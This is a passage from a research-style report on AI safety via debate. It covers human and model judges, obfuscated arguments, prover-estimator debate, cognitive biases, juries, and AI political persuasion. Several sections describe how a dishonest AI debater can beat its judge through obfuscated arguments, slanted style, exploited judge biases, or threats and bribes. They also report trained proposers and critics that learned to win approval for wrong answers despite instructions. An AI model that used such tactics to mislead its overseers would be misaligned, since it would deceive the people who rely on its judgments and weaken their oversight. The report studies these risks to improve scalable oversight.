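The debate studies contain some evidence of the harm. After reading a debate, 16% of the people who had been right about a technology question switched to the false answer, as did 15% in the COVID-19 study. Neither study included people who answered twice without a debate, so some of those who switched might have done so anyway. Hearing from a second AI may also let people hold on to a mistake. Among COVID-19 judges who were at least 70% confident in a wrong verdict, 42% changed their minds with a lone consultant and 33% with a debate, though that difference could be chance (p = 0.29).

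But more people moved towards the truth than away from it. Average confidence rose in the technology debates, and in the COVID-19 debates confidence moved about 15 points towards the correct verdict, for sceptics and mainstream judges alike.

These people were unsure to begin with, however. Before the debates, between 41% and 64% of them were right, so there were many mistakes to correct. False balance is a worry about facts that nearly everyone already accepts. The switching rates allow a rough estimate of how debate would do there:

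accuracy after = share right at first × (1 − share of them who switch) + share wrong at first × share of them who switch

| Right before the debate | After, at the technology study's rates | After, at the COVID-19 study's rates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59% | 65% |
| 70% | 69% | 73% |
| 95% | 82% | 83% |

On these assumptions, a debate stops helping once about 69% to 75% of people have the right answer, and it would considerably lower accuracy on a fact that 95% of people know. The last row is probably too pessimistic, since people hold on to familiar facts more firmly than to guesses about exascale computing. Nobody has run the experiment, but several of the model judges started above 80% and gained nothing, which is a weak parallel.

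The two kinds of experiment also measure different things. Koehler asked people how divided experts were, as did Dixon and Clarke, but neither debate team did. Someone might leave a debate with the right answer about a vaccine and a wrong impression of how many doctors would dispute it. The side arguing for the right answer can try to prevent that by stating how strong the consensus is, which a reporter aiming for balance may leave out. But the other side can deny it, and a judge without a source to check has to decide whom to believe.

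## How can the false side still win a debate?

A debater arguing for the true answer helps only if it can find the flaw in the opposing argument and the judge accepts it as a flaw. The other debater can therefore win by making its argument too large for anyone to find the mistake, or by exploiting a weakness in how the judge decides.

### A mistake that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob could always say which half of Alice's count was wrong because he could count the primes himself. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) describes cases where he couldn't. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes that nobody has been able to find. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, so both debaters know it has factors. Alice claims that it has none, because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. Bob knows that at least one of these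 statements is false, but if he could reliably say which, he could find the factors.

Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. They don't expect the RSA example to fool a judge, since an honest debater could explain that testing a number is much easier than factoring it. They worried more about debates they ran between people on physics questions, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. For every physics question they studied, it seemed possible to build a false case that they couldn't distinguish from an honest one.

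The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the mistake in its argument is. It can support its answer with ten independent claims, each of which would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. Since its answer is wrong, the chance that all ten are true is about 1 in 1,000, so its argument almost certainly includes at least one false claim.

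An invented example shows the judge's difficulty. Alice's false argument has 1,000 steps, one of them wrong, and neither debater knows which. Bob can say only that each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the wrong one. If the judge checks ten steps, the chance of finding the error is 1%. In another debate, Alice's 1,000 steps are all correct, and a dishonest Bob makes the same complaint. The judge again checks ten steps and finds nothing wrong. A judge who started out 50% sure that the argument was sound has learned almost nothing:

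probability that the argument is sound = 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 50.3%

The judge would have to check 900 steps to be 91% sure.

Rejecting every long argument wouldn't solve the problem, because honest arguments can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest physics arguments, and each already had about 30 claims. The debaters' probabilities for the smallest claims differed by at most four percentage points, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater.

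Experts are often right for reasons they can't turn into a short argument. A physicist may know from years of experience that an answer is wrong but be unable to find the bad step in an unfamiliar 1,000-step argument. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably expose a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it would take many errors to overturn its conclusion. Other teams have mostly tested debates of only a few hundred words, which provide little evidence about this problem.

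### Letting Bob be unsure

The 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out every step, which takes a lot of computation for a large task. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's role. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, now gives probabilities for them rather than having to say which is false. Alice then has to show where his probabilities are wrong.

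1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. The computer draws a yes or a no using Bob's probability, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims whose answers would settle it.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
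4. The computer draws answers to the subclaims using Bob's probabilities and works out whether the larger claim comes out true. Alice gains or loses according to whether she was right about the direction of Bob's error.
5. Alice chooses one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 on it for a higher stake.
6. At the last level, the human judge rules on one small claim, and this ruling replaces the computer's draw.

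The reward in each round is:

Alice's reward = stake × direction × (result − Bob's earlier probability)

The direction is 1 if Alice said "too low", −1 if she said "too high" and 0 if she said "about right". The result is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

Suppose Alice splits her false 1,000-step argument into ten parts, each part into ten groups, and each group into ten steps. If Bob had to choose which branch to attack, he would find the error by luck in one debate out of 1,000. Under the new rules, he says that the whole argument is wrong but that each part has a 90% chance of being sound. Alice picks a part and says 90% is too low. To keep the sums simple, suppose the judge could rule on that part directly. Nine times out of ten it is sound and she gains 0.1 of the stake. Otherwise it contains the error and she loses 0.9. Her average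 gain is:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The same happens further down, where Bob says 99% and then 99.9%. Alice can gain only if she knows more than Bob about where the error is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a Bob with somewhat more computing power than Alice can give probabilities that, on average, she can't tell from the truth, which removes this advantage.

If Alice's answer is right, a dishonest Bob gets caught. Suppose he gives her answer a 10% chance of being true. Alice says this is too low and splits the answer into subclaims. If Bob then gives honest, high probabilities for the subclaims, the answer is counted as true and Alice gains 0.9 of the stake. If he stays consistent by doubting one of the subclaims, she keeps splitting the part he doubts until the judge rules that it is true. The stakes rise at each level so that her final gain outweighs anything she lost earlier.

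### What the protocol gives up

Bob can also use small doubts against a sound argument. If all ten parts have to be right, he can give each a 90% chance and still insist that one of them is wrong. No single estimate is then off by more than ten points, so Alice gains little by exposing it. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires arguments that small errors can't overturn, a condition called stability:

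chance that the main answer changes ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one subclaim's answer changes

A smaller ρ means a sturdier argument. In the earlier example of 66 supporting papers out of 99, at least 17 would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is about 4 (66 ÷ 17). With only 50 supporting papers, one error is enough, so ρ is 50. An argument with ten parts that must all be right has a ρ of 10.

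The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows roughly as ρ raised to the number of levels. With three levels, that is about 64 debates when ρ is 4 and 1,000 when ρ is 10. Needing 1,000 debates is no better than letting Bob guess where the error is.

The protocol is designed to reject arguments that are too fragile, whether they are true or false. Rejecting a true argument is the safer mistake when the aim is to avoid rewarding falsehoods. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that software could check formal proofs of the mathematical claims, which usually depend on every step, while debate handles claims based on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

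The proof has other limits:

- The honest prover must be able to answer every subclaim correctly.
- Bob's computing cost includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 64 for splits into two and about a billion for splits into ten, so a practical version would need small splits.
- The proof shows that a good enough Bob exists, but the method it uses to construct him needs the true answers. Training would have to find him without them.
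- The guarantee concerns average rewards over many questions, and the judge can still be wrong about a particular one.

The main theorem in an earlier preprint had an error, which the July 2026 version corrects by defining stability differently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave tests with language models to future work.

The theorem also treats the human judge's rulings as the truth. If the judge makes systematic errors, a prover that follows the incentives will learn to give answers that match them. The paper lists protection against such errors as an open problem.

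### A judge who errs in a predictable direction

A judge's predictable mistakes do more harm than random ones because a debater can learn to cause them. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) compares this to finding a bug in the human judge. It adds that bribes and threats could work even if the debater couldn't carry them out, since the judge only has to believe them.

Human debaters have benefited from such weaknesses. Michael and colleagues examined the roughly two dozen verdicts that judges got wrong in debates between people. In 38% of them, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 29% the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition. In 13%, the judge had relied on superficial features of the debaters' behavior.

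Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, ran a controlled test of the effect of style. They had language models debate who was guilty in four short detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original mystery had been most inclined to blame. Each debater spoke three times and could interpret the story's facts but not invent any.

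Each story had one plain debate and 16 in which one side used a slanted style, for 68 debates in total. The four styles were early framing, faulty logic, technical jargon and extra length. The side accusing the culprit used the style in half of the slanted debates, and its opponent used it in the other half. The team analysed the verdicts of 369 people, each of whom read one debate and earned a bonus for choosing correctly.

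Overall, using a slanted style moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four individual styles ranged from 7.1 points for faulty logic to 11.1 for extra length. None of the four was statistically significant on its own, and there wasn't enough evidence to say that any style worked better than another.

This is good evidence that style can sway people even when an opponent replies. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because the team kept a slanted debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the slanted side and none away from it, and rewrote the others until they passed. A typical slanted debate would probably have a smaller effect. But training a debater to win also selects for whatever sways the judge, so these debates may be a fair guide to what a trained debater would produce.

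The shift also favoured whichever side used the slanted style, including the side defending the true answer. Two equally skilled debaters would both use whatever works, and in the earlier log-odds illustration their equal skill cancels out. This experiment can't show whether that happens with real judges, because only one side used the style at a time. Faulty logic, for example, might help the side with the weaker case more, since the other side has less need of it. The team also told the models which styles to use, so the study doesn't show how often training would produce them, although the DeepMind critics did learn to rely on superficial appeals.

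The judges were also right only about half the time, so the evidence in the debates gave them little help. Style matters most in such close cases. Assuming that the effects of style and evidence simply add up, the same log-odds arithmetic implies that a style effect that moves a judge 8.6 points from an even split would lower the accuracy of a judge who is right 88% of the time by only about 4 points.

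Speaking order seemed to matter even more. People were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story had a fixed speaking order, so this compares two stories with two others. The difference might instead reflect how hard the stories were, and four stories are too few to tell.

People who noticed the slant seemed to resist it. The 30% who correctly named the slanted side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, they named the side after giving their verdict, and people may be quicker to call a side slanted once they have decided against it.

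### Would a jury help?

According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata show in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (2026) that a judge's systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win. They argue that a diverse jury could reduce this risk because its members might not all share the same weakness. They also argue that judges must be reliable on every claim to which a debater could steer the argument, not just accurate on average.

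Suppose a debate could end on any of 1,000 small claims, and the judge is wrong about ten of them. The judge would be right 99% of the time if the final claim were chosen at random, but a dishonest debater that knows the ten and can steer the debate to one of them would always win.

Now suppose there are three judges, each wrong about its own random set of ten claims. The majority is wrong about a claim only if at least two judges are. This happens for 0.3 claims on average, and there is about a 74% chance that it happens for none. But if all three judges are wrong about the same ten claims, the debater can still win every time, and adding more judges with the same errors doesn't help.

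*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for the cases in between. It measures how much the share of wrong votes varies from one question to the next:

variation = e × (1 − e) × (1 + (K − 1) × c) ÷ K

Here e is each judge's error rate, K is the number of judges and c is the correlation between their errors. When the variation is small, every question gets about the same share of wrong votes, so correct votes always outnumber wrong ones if the judges are good. With an error rate of 20%, the variation is 0.16 for one judge and 0.053 for three independent judges. If the correlation is 0.8, it only falls to 0.139 with three judges and 0.132 with nine.

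The study found that its best judges shared most of their mistakes. The best of ten three-judge panels was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge.

People may differ from one another more than models do, and a majority vote helped people a little in the technology debates, but those debaters had not been trained against the jury. Such training would favor whatever misleads most of the jury's members. Voudouris and colleagues leave open how best to combine the judges' confidence, how diverse the judges should be, whether they should discuss the case, and whether a jury should include both people and models.

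### The usual precautions

Researchers have adopted or proposed several safeguards, each aimed at a particular error.

| Precaution | Error it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of the answers and compare verdicts | The judge prefers a position | The judge prefers a style |
| Have both debaters write at the same time | The last speaker has an advantage | Neither can answer the other until the next round |
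| Limit the number of words | The judge prefers longer text | A subtle error may take longer to explain |
| Verify quotes | A debater invents evidence | A debater misinterprets a real quote |
| Require at least one more round before a verdict | The judge decides before hearing a reply | The judge misses the point of the reply |
| Let the opponent question a saved copy of a debater | A debater changes what a vague statement meant | Nobody can find the false step |
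| Use several judges | One judge has an unusual weakness | The judges share a weakness |

The saved copy comes from Barnes and Christiano's experiments. It preserves the debater as it was when it made a statement, without access to the later debate. If its explanation of that statement differs from what the debater says afterward, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction.

Warning the judge doesn't seem to be enough. In their 2026 training runs without a critic, Kenton and colleagues told the model judge to ignore persuasive language. They also told it to reject any solution that relied on an advanced result without proving it, because the proposer might cite results that don't exist. The proposer still learned to win approval for wrong answers.

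Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues suggest borrowing the checklists that some researchers have proposed for court judges, with separate questions about the evidence, the logic and the replies. In the detective study, 242 people explained their verdicts. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. A checklist might lead more people to look for physical evidence, but those who already did may just have been more careful readers.

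## Is it the opposing structure that makes persuasive AI safe to use, or would weaker models do as well?

Training a model to win debates also trains it to find whatever sways a judge, so a developer might prefer models that aren't very persuasive. Michael and colleagues' 2023 study is the best test of that approach because it has results from human judges for a weaker persuader (GPT-4) and stronger ones (skilled people) in both formats.

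| | Weaker persuader (GPT-4) | Stronger persuader (skilled people) |
|---|---|---|
| One side argues (consultancy) | 80% | 74% |
| Two sides argue (debate) | 78% | 84% |

The stronger persuaders lowered judges' accuracy by 6 percentage points in consultancy and raised it by 6 points in debate. But each figure comes from only 76 to 154 sessions. Even if every session were independent, a 12-point difference between the two effects would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The stronger persuaders were also skilled people, who differ from GPT-4 in more than persuasiveness.

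Other teams have filled in some of the same cells with different persuaders.

| Judges and task | Weaker and stronger persuaders | One side argues | Two sides argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judges, hidden stories (Khan and colleagues) | Tournament debaters, from worst to best | Fell | Rose |
| People, hidden stories (Khan and colleagues) | Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo, then GPT-4-Turbo | No overall figure | From below 86% to 88% |
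| Model judge, hidden stories (Arnesen and colleagues) | The same model before and after training to win | No clear change | Rose 4 points |
| Model judge, nothing hidden (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues) | Five debaters of differing skill | Not compared | Little change |
| People, quiz questions (Liu, Salvi and colleagues) | Paid people, then Claude 3.5 Sonnet | From 70.2% to 68.8% | Not tested |
| People, index funds (Greubel and colleagues) | Lay advisers, then GPT-5 mini | From 64.5% to 60.8% | Not tested |

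In these comparisons, a more persuasive lone adviser never made judges more accurate, and a more persuasive pair of debaters never made them clearly less accurate. The rise in accuracy with more persuasive debaters is less dependable than this overall pattern, because it comes from questions about stories that the judge couldn't read.

### What a cap on persuasiveness would cost

A weak lone adviser does less damage when it is wrong and less good when it is right. In the quiz, people who heard a paid human instead of Claude were 7.3 points more accurate when the persuader argued for the wrong answer, but 4.4 points less accurate when it argued for the correct one. Which adviser is better depends on how often it takes the right side:

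break-even share = gain on wrong answers ÷ (gain on wrong answers + loss on correct answers)

This comes to 62% for the quiz (7.3 ÷ 11.7) and 67% for the index funds (14.4 ÷ 21.5). If an adviser is right more often than that, people do better with the more persuasive one, assuming they trust a reliable adviser as much as they trusted these. A cap on persuasiveness therefore makes sense for a sales chatbot that a company can instruct to argue for either answer, but not for an assistant that is right 80% of the time.

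A developer can also limit how persuasive a model is without switching to a weaker one. In the contest with champion debaters, the AI's lead disappeared when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. Khan and colleagues found that extra rounds of questions made lone consultants less persuasive, whichever answer they defended, and made the model judges more accurate.

In debate, weaker persuaders cost accuracy, as the 2024 trials with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo showed.

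Someone building a tool might be choosing between a weak model alone and a pair of strong debaters. In the first table, accuracy is 80% with the weak model and 84% with the debaters, a difference too small to distinguish from zero with these samples. But GPT-4 did well as a lone consultant only because it was bad at defending wrong answers, and later models will probably be better at it. Most investors chose the worse fund after GPT-5 mini, a small model, promoted it.

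### Checked quotes

The two formats differ in one respect by design, but other features of the experiments, such as the software that checked quotes, might explain why debate did better. When Khan and colleagues surveyed their human judges partway through the project, 81% of the 16 who replied said they mostly relied on quotes to decide. Model judges also did worse in both formats without quotes.

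However, the lone consultants could use the same checked quotes, and their judges were still less accurate. In the COVID-19 study, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy even though no software checked the sources. Quotes seem to raise accuracy in both formats, but they don't seem to explain why debate does better.

Letting people check a lone AI's claims may not protect them either. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people read long answers by GPT-4 and could research them online, and half also got GPT-4's advice on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. An opposing AI would at least have pointed out which claims to look up.

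Quotes could still explain why judges are more accurate when debaters are more skilled. Khan and colleagues removed the quotes at only one skill level, so we don't know whether better debaters would help a judge who has no quotes to check.

### A second opinion

Perhaps judges benefit from hearing from someone with no stake in the first answer, and the exchange of arguments adds little. In two sets of experiments, most of debate's gain came without any such exchange. It came from the critic's opening stance in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, and from two separate opposing speeches in those by Arnesen and colleagues.

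Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a method that involves no persuasion. A person and an AI judge the same case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. In the usual arrangement, a person sees the AI's advice and accepts or rejects it. The new method beat this on all ten datasets, which included medical diagnosis and spotting misinformation. On the four datasets where the AI also explained its advice, the method still did better in almost every case. Berger and colleagues attribute this to people's difficulty in telling good AI advice from bad.

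The AI could be as persuasive as it liked under this method and do no harm, since nobody hears its case. But the method needs people who can already judge the question fairly well. If everyone's errors are independent, its accuracy is:

h² + 2 × h × (1 − h) × a

Here h is each person's accuracy and a is the AI's. On Khan and colleagues' stories, people without help were right 60% of the time, and GPT-4-Turbo was right 92.5% of the time when it had the text. The formula gives 80%, while people who read debates reached 88%. A second opinion alone would therefore probably not have matched debate on those questions, although the estimate depends on the errors being independent.

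Adding a second consultant isn't enough either, since it didn't match debate on the programming problems. The judge needed someone to examine the first answer. That requires less than a full debate and would be cheaper to build.

A checker may lose its independence in training, though, since even the DeepMind critics told to confirm correct solutions learned to attack them. A developer who wants an independent checker would have to leave it untrained or reward it for being right, which requires an answer key.

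### Honesty training

AI companies train their models to be truthful, so a model defending a false answer may argue for it weakly. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* guarded against this by requiring each debater to keep to a general position on the topic, because two truthful models might otherwise end up giving the same answer in different words. Some of the accuracy that researchers credit to debate could come from models arguing weakly for false answers.

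Honesty training can't be the main reason that debate beats consultancy, because consultants have had the same training. The human debaters in Michael and colleagues' study had no honesty training, and having an opponent still helped their judges.

Honesty training may still have raised accuracy in both formats, which is one reason to doubt that the results would hold for deceptive models.

### Equal skill and equal space

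Experimenters usually use the same model for both debaters and give each the same number of words. The tournament results show how much it matters that the models match. GPT-4-Turbo with 32 drafts beat GPT-3.5-Turbo with eight drafts in 82% of their debates, and each argued both sides of every question. Even if GPT-4-Turbo won every debate when it defended the correct answer, it must have won 64% of those when it defended the wrong one to average 82%. The judge was therefore right at most 36% of the time when the stronger debater defended the wrong answer, which is worse than guessing.

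So an opposing debater protects a judge only when it is skilled enough. This is the strongest caveat to the case for debate, and it comes from the same experiment that provides the best evidence for debate.

Unequal space does similar damage in training, as the DeepMind team's unrestricted critics showed. The total amount of text matters less. In Khan and colleagues' early trials with people, the two debaters together wrote more than a single consultant, but debate kept its lead after the team equalized the totals. It also led in a trial with arguments of 80 to 110 words and arguments of 300 to 350 words. None of those trials gave one debater more space than the other, so the effect of unequal space on human judges is unknown.

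### An experiment to separate the explanations

One experiment could test most of these explanations by varying skill, format and quote-checking independently, which makes eight groups. Each group would have human judges and questions with known answers. Each person should judge just one question, so that nobody learns the persuader's habits, and a coin toss should decide whether a lone adviser defends the right answer.

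The same model should argue at both levels of skill, for example by writing one draft or picking the best of 16, so that the stronger persuader doesn't also know more. The researchers would have to measure skill by how often people side with the model, since different things persuade people and model judges. Honesty training can make a model argue less hard for a false answer, so the debaters should be models that will defend a false answer as hard as a true one.

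Three more groups would help: one with no adviser, one with a critic that is free to agree, and one with a weaker debater defending the correct answer.

| If this is what matters | The experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Opposition | Skill raises accuracy with two sides and lowers it with one, whether or not software checks the quotes |
| Checked quotes | Skill stops helping in debate when nobody checks the quotes |
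| A second opinion | A critic that may agree helps as much as an assigned opponent |
| Honesty training | Debate loses its lead once the debaters defend false answers wholeheartedly |
| Equal skill | Debate loses its lead when the weaker debater has the correct answer |

To detect a difference between accuracies of 60% and 70%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing a real effect, the experiment needs:

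people per group = 7.85 × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 350

The more interesting test is whether skill has opposite effects in the two formats, which requires comparing four groups at once. By the same reasoning, detecting a 12-point swing like the one in the first table takes about 360 people per group. Eight such groups and the three extra ones come to about 4,000 people.

| Study | Judges | Judgements per protocol |
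|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 19 people, who also debated | 76 to 154 |
| Khan and colleagues, final test | 21 | About 240 |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 | 448 |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | 507 | 80 to 127 |

Only Rahman and colleagues passed 350, by asking the same people many times. Verdicts from one person tend to be similar. If the correlation between them were 0.1, the 448 consultancies, at about 6.6 per person, would provide as much information as one verdict from each of roughly 290 people.

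The technology study avoided that problem by giving each person one session, but its groups were small. The team calculated that it needed at least 200 people, 20 for each combination of protocol and prior belief, assuming a "medium" effect. When accuracy is near 50%, a medium effect is a difference of about 25 percentage points between two groups. With groups of 92 and 80 people, the study could reliably detect a gap between debate and consultancy only if it was about 21 points or more, and the observed gap was 9.

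An experiment with 4,000 people would be large for this field but not for research on persuasion. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran almost 19,000 conversations to compare AI with expert humans.

### Who provides the opponent?

In a laboratory, the researcher makes sure that there are two debaters. Outside it, anyone running the model can turn it into a one-sided persuader by not asking for the other side, which takes no technical skill. A company can enforce the debate format in its own app, but not in products that customers build with its model, and even less among people who download an open model.

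Political campaigns already use one-sided AI persuaders. During the 2026 US midterm elections, several vendors sold agents that text voters. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, the campaign supplies its website, speeches and press releases, and one vendor's founder says the agent will discuss only that material. This reduces the risk of invented claims, but it also reproduces the main weakness of consultancy, where judges went wrong because the consultant left out evidence against its own side. A voter can question the agent for hours without learning a fact that the campaign didn't supply. Most states don't require campaigns to tell voters that they are texting with an AI.

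People may also choose advisers who agree with them. Myers and Rosenbluth (2025), in *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*, report that some public chatbots, such as X's Grok, are openly intended to reflect their owners' views. The COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues suggests that advisers who agree with their judges would do little to correct mistakes. In consultancies where the adviser happened to share the judge's first opinion, judges who began with a wrong verdict corrected themselves in only 19% of 90 sessions, compared with 45% after a debate. Overall accuracy among judges whose adviser agreed with them rose only from 60.0% to 61.3%.

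### Would rival persuaders cancel out?

If competing campaigns each have a bot, the bots could roughly offset each other in the vote count without any enforcement, but that wouldn't help any voter to judge. Suppose one party's bots move a thousand people one way and the other party's bots move a thousand people the other way. The result doesn't change, but each of those two thousand people has heard only one side. This is consultancy with the sides assigned at random, which left quiz takers and investors no more accurate than people without an adviser.

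Rival bots can work as a debate only if the same person talks to both. In KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026), Marty Santalucia, whose firm trains such agents, says 5% to 10% of people respond. If replies to the two parties' bots were independent, 0.25% to 1% of people would talk to both. The real overlap is probably larger, since some people like to answer texts, but most of those who reply would still hear only one side.

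The bots would also need to be about equally good and equally common. Experts told KERA News that Republicans had been taking up AI faster than Democrats, although Santalucia's firm works for Democrats. Myers and Rosenbluth report a warning from the 77,000-person study of political persuasion about a "substantial persuasive advantage to powerful actors". A rich campaign facing a poor one is more like GPT-4-Turbo debating GPT-3.5-Turbo than a model debating a copy of itself.

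### Getting people to listen

Other writers doubt that persuasive bots matter much, with or without opponents. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, makes a similar case with evidence from the midterms. He writes that people in experiments sign up for a long conversation, while a campaign has to interrupt people who would rather be doing something else. In one campaign, 1.7% of targeted voters responded to the chatbots. Rand, who worked on the large British study, makes the same point in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

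Tadepalli also looks for an effect on election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans, and the polls then underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is evidence against a large effect from the advertisements, but we can learn little from it about conversations. Polls also miss for many reasons, so the advertisements could easily have had a small effect that this comparison can't detect.

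The bots can be useful to a campaign despite low response rates, because texts are cheap. Santalucia's firm told CBS News that it had sent more than 3 million messages and had over 35,000 conversations. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. By that estimate, AI is a quarter to a half cheaper.

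Tadepalli limits his argument to political and social media persuasion, where campaigns have to win people's attention. Someone who asks a chatbot which fund to buy has already given it their attention.

Scarce attention is also a problem for debate. Reading both sides takes longer than reading one, and sessions in the COVID-19 study averaged about 11 minutes. Few people will spend that long on an ordinary question. If they can skip the second speaker, many will, and they will then have heard only one side, as in consultancy. A tool might need to show only one short objection beside each answer, although the evidence that a critic's opening is enough comes from tests with AI judges, not people.

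### Who chooses the two answers?

The researchers in these studies also chose the answers and made sure that exactly one was correct. In a working tool, a person asks an open question and something has to propose the candidates. If the right answer isn't among them, the best possible debate ends in a mistake:

overall accuracy = chance that the pair includes the right answer × judge accuracy

If the options include the right answer 80% of the time, and the judge then picks it 88% of the time, the tool is right about 70% of the time. Whoever writes the options can also influence the outcome. For example, a bank could hold a fair debate between two of its own funds and leave out a competitor's fund that is cheaper than both. Proposer-critic debate partly avoids this problem because the judge can reject the single answer proposed, but the tool must then find another.

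Some questions have no correct answer. On moral dilemmas, a model judge mostly picked the same side whichever model argued for it. A tool can still show people the best case for each side of a dilemma or policy, which may be useful. But the reason for allowing more persuasive debaters was that they made judges more accurate, and that reason doesn't apply when no answer is correct. A tool would therefore need to distinguish disputes over facts from disputes over values before starting a debate.

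The clearest examples of two-adviser tools are research prototypes. Rahman and colleagues have published the code for the one in their COVID-19 study. The researchers supplied the advisers' reference material, so a public version would need someone trustworthy to supply it.

Elasky and colleagues found a more modest use by accident. They ran debates on BigCodeBench, a set of automatically graded programming tasks, and the transcripts revealed tasks whose descriptions didn't match their tests. The team audited these tasks and built a corrected version of the benchmark. The readers were researchers looking for errors, and they could settle any disagreement by looking at the test.
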